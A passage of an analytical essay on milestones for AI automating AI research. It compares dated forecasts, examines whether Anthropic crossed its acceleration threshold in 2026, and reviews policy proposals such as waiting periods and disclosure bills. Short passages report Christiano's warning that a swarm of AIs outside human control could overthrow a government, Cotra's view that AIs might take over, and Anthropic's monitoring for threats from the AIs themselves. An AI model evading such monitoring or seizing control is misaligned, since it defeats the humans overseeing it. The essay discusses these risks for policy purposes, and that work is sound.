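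His dates are for an Automated Coder and for TED-AI. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecaster who appears to be Greenblatt first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After going through his numbers, he settled on slightly later dates that were close to Lifland's, somewhat earlier for the coder and somewhat later for TED-AI. He warned that these views were not very stable, and he gave them in April, before the METR report.

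Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In his November lectures, he predicted much faster gains in AI capabilities within the next year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). This is a forecast about the speed of progress rather than the date of a milestone, since AIs could produce these gains while still depending on human researchers. He also warned that a swarm of AIs outside human control could try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as 2027. He gave that year as an early possibility, not a median estimate.

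Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project's new dates are slightly too early. On thezvi he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed AI down and nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He agrees that dates should be earlier than most people had thought, but says forecasters should have moved them months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace.

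Ramez Naam did not move towards earlier dates. In November, Naam reported that the length of real tasks at OpenAI that AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would imply.

### The same milestone, different dates

| Target | Forecast | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| Research adequacy | By about 2028, perhaps already reached | Cotra, April 2026 |
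| Research parity | Around 2030, by adding her estimates | Cotra, April 2026 |
| Full automation of AI research | 10% by the end of 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 |
| SAR | Likely in 2027 without a slowdown | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
| SAR | Under 50% in 2027 | Mowshowitz, November 2026 |
| Research supremacy | Around 2031, by adding her estimates | Cotra, April 2026 |
| TED-AI, or Cotra's close equivalent | 5% by the end of 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 |
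| TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
| Self-sufficient AI | 2.5% by the end of 2026, more likely than not by early 2036 | Cotra, January 2026 |
| Self-sufficient AI | Perhaps never | Timothy B. Lee, in his debate with Cotra |

The table omits the Automated Coder because the April medians are out of date. An SAR also has to be able to do all the coding, so forecasters who expect one in 2027 must expect an Automated Coder by then.

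The forecasts for AI research differ most between Cotra's 2030 for parity and the AI Futures Project's 2027 for an SAR. Lifland and colleagues describe an SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AIs alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. No company has a team that strong, so an SAR is a harder milestone than parity and can't come before it. Different definitions therefore don't explain why the SAR forecast is earlier.

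Most of the gap probably comes from when people made the forecasts. As late as August, Lifland expected an SAR around 2030, close to the date for parity that Cotra had forecast in April, and Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2028. METR published its report after those August forecasts. The difference between Cotra's spring estimates and the project's November ones therefore reflects both disagreement between forecasters and seven months of news.

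Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree about the same target, in the same month and with access to the same report. But "likely" and "not so far under 50%" might be only ten or twenty percentage points apart, which would hardly change what either of them thinks people should prepare for.

Naam's disagreement is larger, and internal company data could partly resolve it. Greenblatt also found that AIs' time horizon is two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, but he saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly. A fixed gap causes a fixed delay, which is a little over six months if the gap is a factor of three and the horizon doubles every four months. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes it does, the delay keeps growing and extrapolations from METR's trend become steadily less useful. Greenblatt wrote before most of the June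 to October data existed, so both may have been right about the periods they each looked at.

Cotra and Lee would still disagree about when AI will be self-sufficient even if they agreed about when it will reach the research milestones, because Lee expects industry to need 10 to 20 years after the first good robot prototype to build enough robots. If an SAR arrived in 2027 and helped design such a prototype by the end of 2028, there would be enough robots between 2038 and 2048 on Lee's estimate. That is at least two years after the date by which Cotra thinks AIs will probably be able to survive alone.

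## What can policymakers do with such milestones?

Milestones give forecasters definite events to put dates on, and officials can plan around those dates. Governments can also write rules that take effect when a milestone is reached. For example, companies might have to protect their models against theft by foreign states once AI research reaches parity.

A milestone can be useful for forecasting but work poorly as a trigger for rules. If nobody recognises parity until a year after it happens, forecasters can still score their forecasts then, but a rule that applies from parity onwards has no effect during that year because nobody knows that it applies.

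### Early enough to act on

Suppose a government needs six months to establish that a company has reached a milestone, and the company then needs 18 months to put protections in place. The milestone that triggers this process has to come at least two years before the danger. If the danger begins at research supremacy, Cotra's April estimates place parity about one year before the danger and adequacy about three years before it. Only adequacy leaves enough time, but Cotra expects AIs to reach it without anyone noticing.

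Supremacy should be easier to recognise, at least from inside a company, because teams with fewer people would get more done. But by then, a company that followed a rule to keep people involved would fall behind a rival that ignored it. A government that wants people to keep a role in AI research would therefore do better to set such a rule while companies still need people.

The production milestones would be easier to enforce. Inspectors can count robots and visit mines, and building enough robots takes time. But in Cotra's sequence they come after research supremacy, so they are no use against dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

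None of the six milestones measures speed, which is a serious gap for policy. The lab in Benjamin Jones's example became 225 times faster without reaching adequacy, and a government would surely want to know about such a speedup. METR similarly criticised the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

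### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds concerns AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now the company's tests cover only AI research, because it thinks that AI systems are probably strongest there and that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers in the policy.

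Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities improve at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

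Doubling the rate of progress more than doubles a year's gain. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times.

The first case is a removal test. AIs that could do all the researchers' jobs would be adequate, but whether they would also reach parity depends partly on their cost. Suppose the researchers cost $1 billion a year and AIs could replace them for $5 billion. The AIs would pass Anthropic's test, but on a budget equal to the researchers' salaries they could supply only about a fifth of the labour, and people working without AI might well achieve more. AIs that had to match the output of researchers who already use AI would be close to supremacy, apart from the cost, but they would be nearer to parity if they only had to match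 researchers working without it.

The second case measures uplift and doesn't correspond to any of the six milestones, because a company could meet it with AIs that would stop working without people.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to the policy, and the threshold has changed considerably:

| Version | Condition | Nearest of Cotra's milestones |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI could fully automate entry-level AI research work | None, because senior researchers may still be essential |
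| March 2025 | AI could cause a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling" | None; it concerns speed |
| February 2026 | AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | None; it concerns speed |
| July 2026, first case | AIs could replace all researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost | Adequacy, and perhaps parity or more |
| July 2026, second case | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | None; it concerns speed |

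Readers of the February version pointed out that the threshold could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now has to make research labour about ten times as productive to keep overall progress at double speed, so a company could double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled its rate of progress.

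By July, the comparison with 2018–2024 was also gone. Progress now has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate the company has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or from the AIs themselves.

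The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even an insider with full access, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a company that paused alone might only let less careful rivals take the lead.

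### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Anthropic had trouble with its thresholds well before November. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold for entry-level research, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It sensibly avoided having to settle the question by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6, as it had already promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

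In its August risk report, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, as Zinner recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR, which saw the private version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

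Nothing important changes between 1.97 and 2. The choice of 2 is as arbitrary as the 25% in Cotra's old definition of full automation, and the measurements are much too rough to distinguish 2 from 1.97.

By November the evidence was stronger. In an eleven-week investigation, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The day after METR published this, Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration already seemed to have been crossed.

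Her reading is reasonable, but the policy's wording leaves some room for doubt. She summarizes it as requiring progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR's central estimate barely meets that condition. The policy also requires twice the rate that Anthropic would expect without AI. METR's estimates imply that progress is only about 1.7 times that rate, though this may be too low because AI was already helping during the comparison period. Neither calculation is precise enough to settle the question.

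Zinner traces how Anthropic's position changed through the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. In the first, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had occurred in the past, and in an amended filing it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment on November 10, it announced that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic stated that this model had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. It also reported that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers.

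These statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. A forecast can therefore trigger action, which helps when most of the evidence arrives late. An acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research that caused it is over.

But outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic kept forecasts for future models, among other material, out of METR's public report, and that the filing doesn't specify which models the company means or how much acceleration it expects from them. On November 5, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of Anthropic's progress and where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

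### Thresholds in law

A threshold in a company's policy binds only that company, and only loosely. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes how the United States could prepare for a threshold that binds more widely. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, wrote it with colleagues in response to AI company employees who want governments to "pace" AI development.

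In Fist and colleagues' version of pacing, the government would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to other work, such as making further automation safer or helping people to use existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits would outweigh the costs, and they worry that governments would implement such rules badly. They therefore intend their recommendations to be worth carrying out even if automated research turns out to be unlikely or harmless.

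Cotra's milestones could supply part of such a threshold, but they are defined by output, so policymakers would still need a separate argument about risk. An AI research sector at parity might be quite safe if people reviewed everything the AIs did, while one short of adequacy might be dangerous if the AIs were fast and nobody checked their work.

Fist and colleagues start with transparency, because much of the best information about automated research stays inside companies. They want to know more about five things:

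- what drives AI progress in general
- which research tasks AI can automate
- how far each company has automated its research
- how companies manage the risks, and what incidents they have had
- what values and principles companies train their models to follow

The second and third are the most relevant to the removal test. But Fist and colleagues would keep disclosure of those two voluntary and legally require only risk management, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and documents describing how models should behave. Voluntary disclosure makes sense if the aim is to avoid burdening companies, but a government can hardly enforce a threshold on automation if companies may withhold figures on how much they have automated. It would need at least a right to see those figures in confidence.

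They also think commercial secrecy is a manageable problem, partly because leading companies probably already know most of the industry-wide technical facts. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it disagrees, at least about the details of its own acceleration.

Fist and colleagues found that the law requires companies to disclose very little of this information. They describe two federal bills from the summer of 2026 that would require somewhat more disclosure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to explain publicly how it considers risk before using a model internally. It would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

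The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to the subject of the milestones. It would require a report when an internal model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The word "unprompted" makes this a test of initiative, so it might exclude an AI that did all of a company's research on instruction but include one that improved a training script without being asked. To get reports on adequacy, a legislator would instead have to ask how much of the research could continue if people stopped giving instructions.

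GovAI describes company frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The wording that companies choose for their thresholds may therefore influence legislation too.

### Rules that need no milestone

Some rules can slow automated research without anyone having to decide which stage it has reached. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One of the five that Diario TI summarises in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic is adopting a 14-day wait for its own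 models.

If each model has to wait 60 days before it can help build the next, five models built in sequence this way take at least 240 days, however capable they are. With a 14-day wait, the minimum is 56 days. The wait starts when a model is ready, which a regulator can check much more easily than whether AI research has reached parity. Someone still has to judge whether the new model is "much more capable", but that is a comparison between two existing systems.

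A waiting period limits how quickly AIs can reach adequacy, parity and supremacy, but it does nothing to keep people necessary. A company could also use the delay to gather a little evidence about uplift, by comparing the pace of its research just before and just after it let staff use the new model. Two weeks is probably too short to learn much, and the comparison would be with the previous model rather than with no AI.

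Amodei also wants regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Diario TI notes that he proposes no specific thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. That agency would need definitions like Cotra's to set them.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which Casar describes as AI too powerful for humans to control. None of the six milestones matches that description, so a law based on one of them would ban something else. AIs at research supremacy might still do as people tell them, and Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over while they still depend on people for physical work.

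### Is any of this a milestone?

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who debated Cotra about the speed of AI progress, would probably object to setting such milestones. He and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb, which produced an unmistakable explosion and changed the course of a war almost immediately. They say that no level of AI capability stands out as the one that matters, and that even a very capable system affects the economy only as people build products with it and reorganise their work. Two equally capable systems could therefore have very different effects depending on where they are used. In their view, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives policymakers nothing to act on, whichever definition the company uses.

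In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) says that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no milestone reached in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. His main example is electricity. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric power and leaving the rest of the factory unchanged, which didn't work. It took 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers. He expects AI to need a similar period of adaptation, even in software engineering.

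The six milestones avoid part of this objection because Cotra defines them by output rather than by an AI system's properties. The production milestones also depend on deployment, so if organisations adapt as slowly as Narayanan expects, those milestones will come later. None of the six implies that everyone loses their job. For example, AI could reach supremacy in AI research while hospitals and law firms carried on much as before.

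Narayanan says his account of AI's effects is correct unless some discontinuity intervenes. He gives recursive self-improvement as an example, though he says he isn't very worried about it. The research milestones are about that possibility, so he and Cotra disagree less about how electricity spread than about whether automated research would spread in the same way.

His point about immediate effects is stronger. In the example of the three-task team, the pace of work stayed the same as the AIs passed adequacy and parity, so no dramatic event marked either point. But a condition can matter in law without producing any event. In many countries, company directors take on new duties to creditors when the company becomes insolvent or is about to, although this may be clear only from accounts drawn up later. Courts then ask what the directors knew or should have known. A rule about research parity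 could work similarly, requiring companies to keep checking for parity and to act when they have good reason to expect it.

Adequacy also matters for a reason that has little to do with speed. As long as AIs can't keep research going alone, the people who do it can stop it by refusing to work. Once AIs are adequate, that power starts to weaken, and by supremacy it has gone. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that warnings about AGI confuse capability with power. The removal test is at least partly about power, because it measures how much depends on people's cooperation. (The researchers would have to act together for this to be worth much, and their employers might replace them.)

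The milestones are still hard to observe, but a government could require companies to let AIs run a few projects alone, and impose modest duties based on the results. Anthropic similarly writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections. A false alarm would then do little harm, and companies would have some protections in place before anyone could be sure they were necessary.

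### Who gets to announce it

Companies may also have reasons to claim or deny that they have reached a named stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong financial incentives to declare AGI, since investors may have put in money expecting it. The incentives reverse when a declaration brings duties, and a company might then prefer to describe the same system as a helpful assistant.

In November, Anthropic had reasons both for and against saying that AI was speeding up its research. It was about to sell shares, and investors might welcome the statement, but it would also invite calls for regulation. The company made its determination in a legal filing, where misleading investors can bring penalties. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. This doesn't mean the determination was wrong, but the public relied heavily on the company to make it.

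Companies could game Cotra's milestones in the same way. A company could claim adequacy based on tiny benchmark gains, or parity after laying off most of its researchers. A company that wanted to deny adequacy could require a person to make the final click in every project and claim that person was indispensable.

A regulator could prevent most of this by choosing the measure, the budget and the length of the test in advance, and by having an outsider judge the result. Amodei proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which Diario TI compares to bank supervision. These evaluators could see whether the person who gives final approval ever changed anything. They would be less useful if the company could still decide how much of their evidence to publish, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence.
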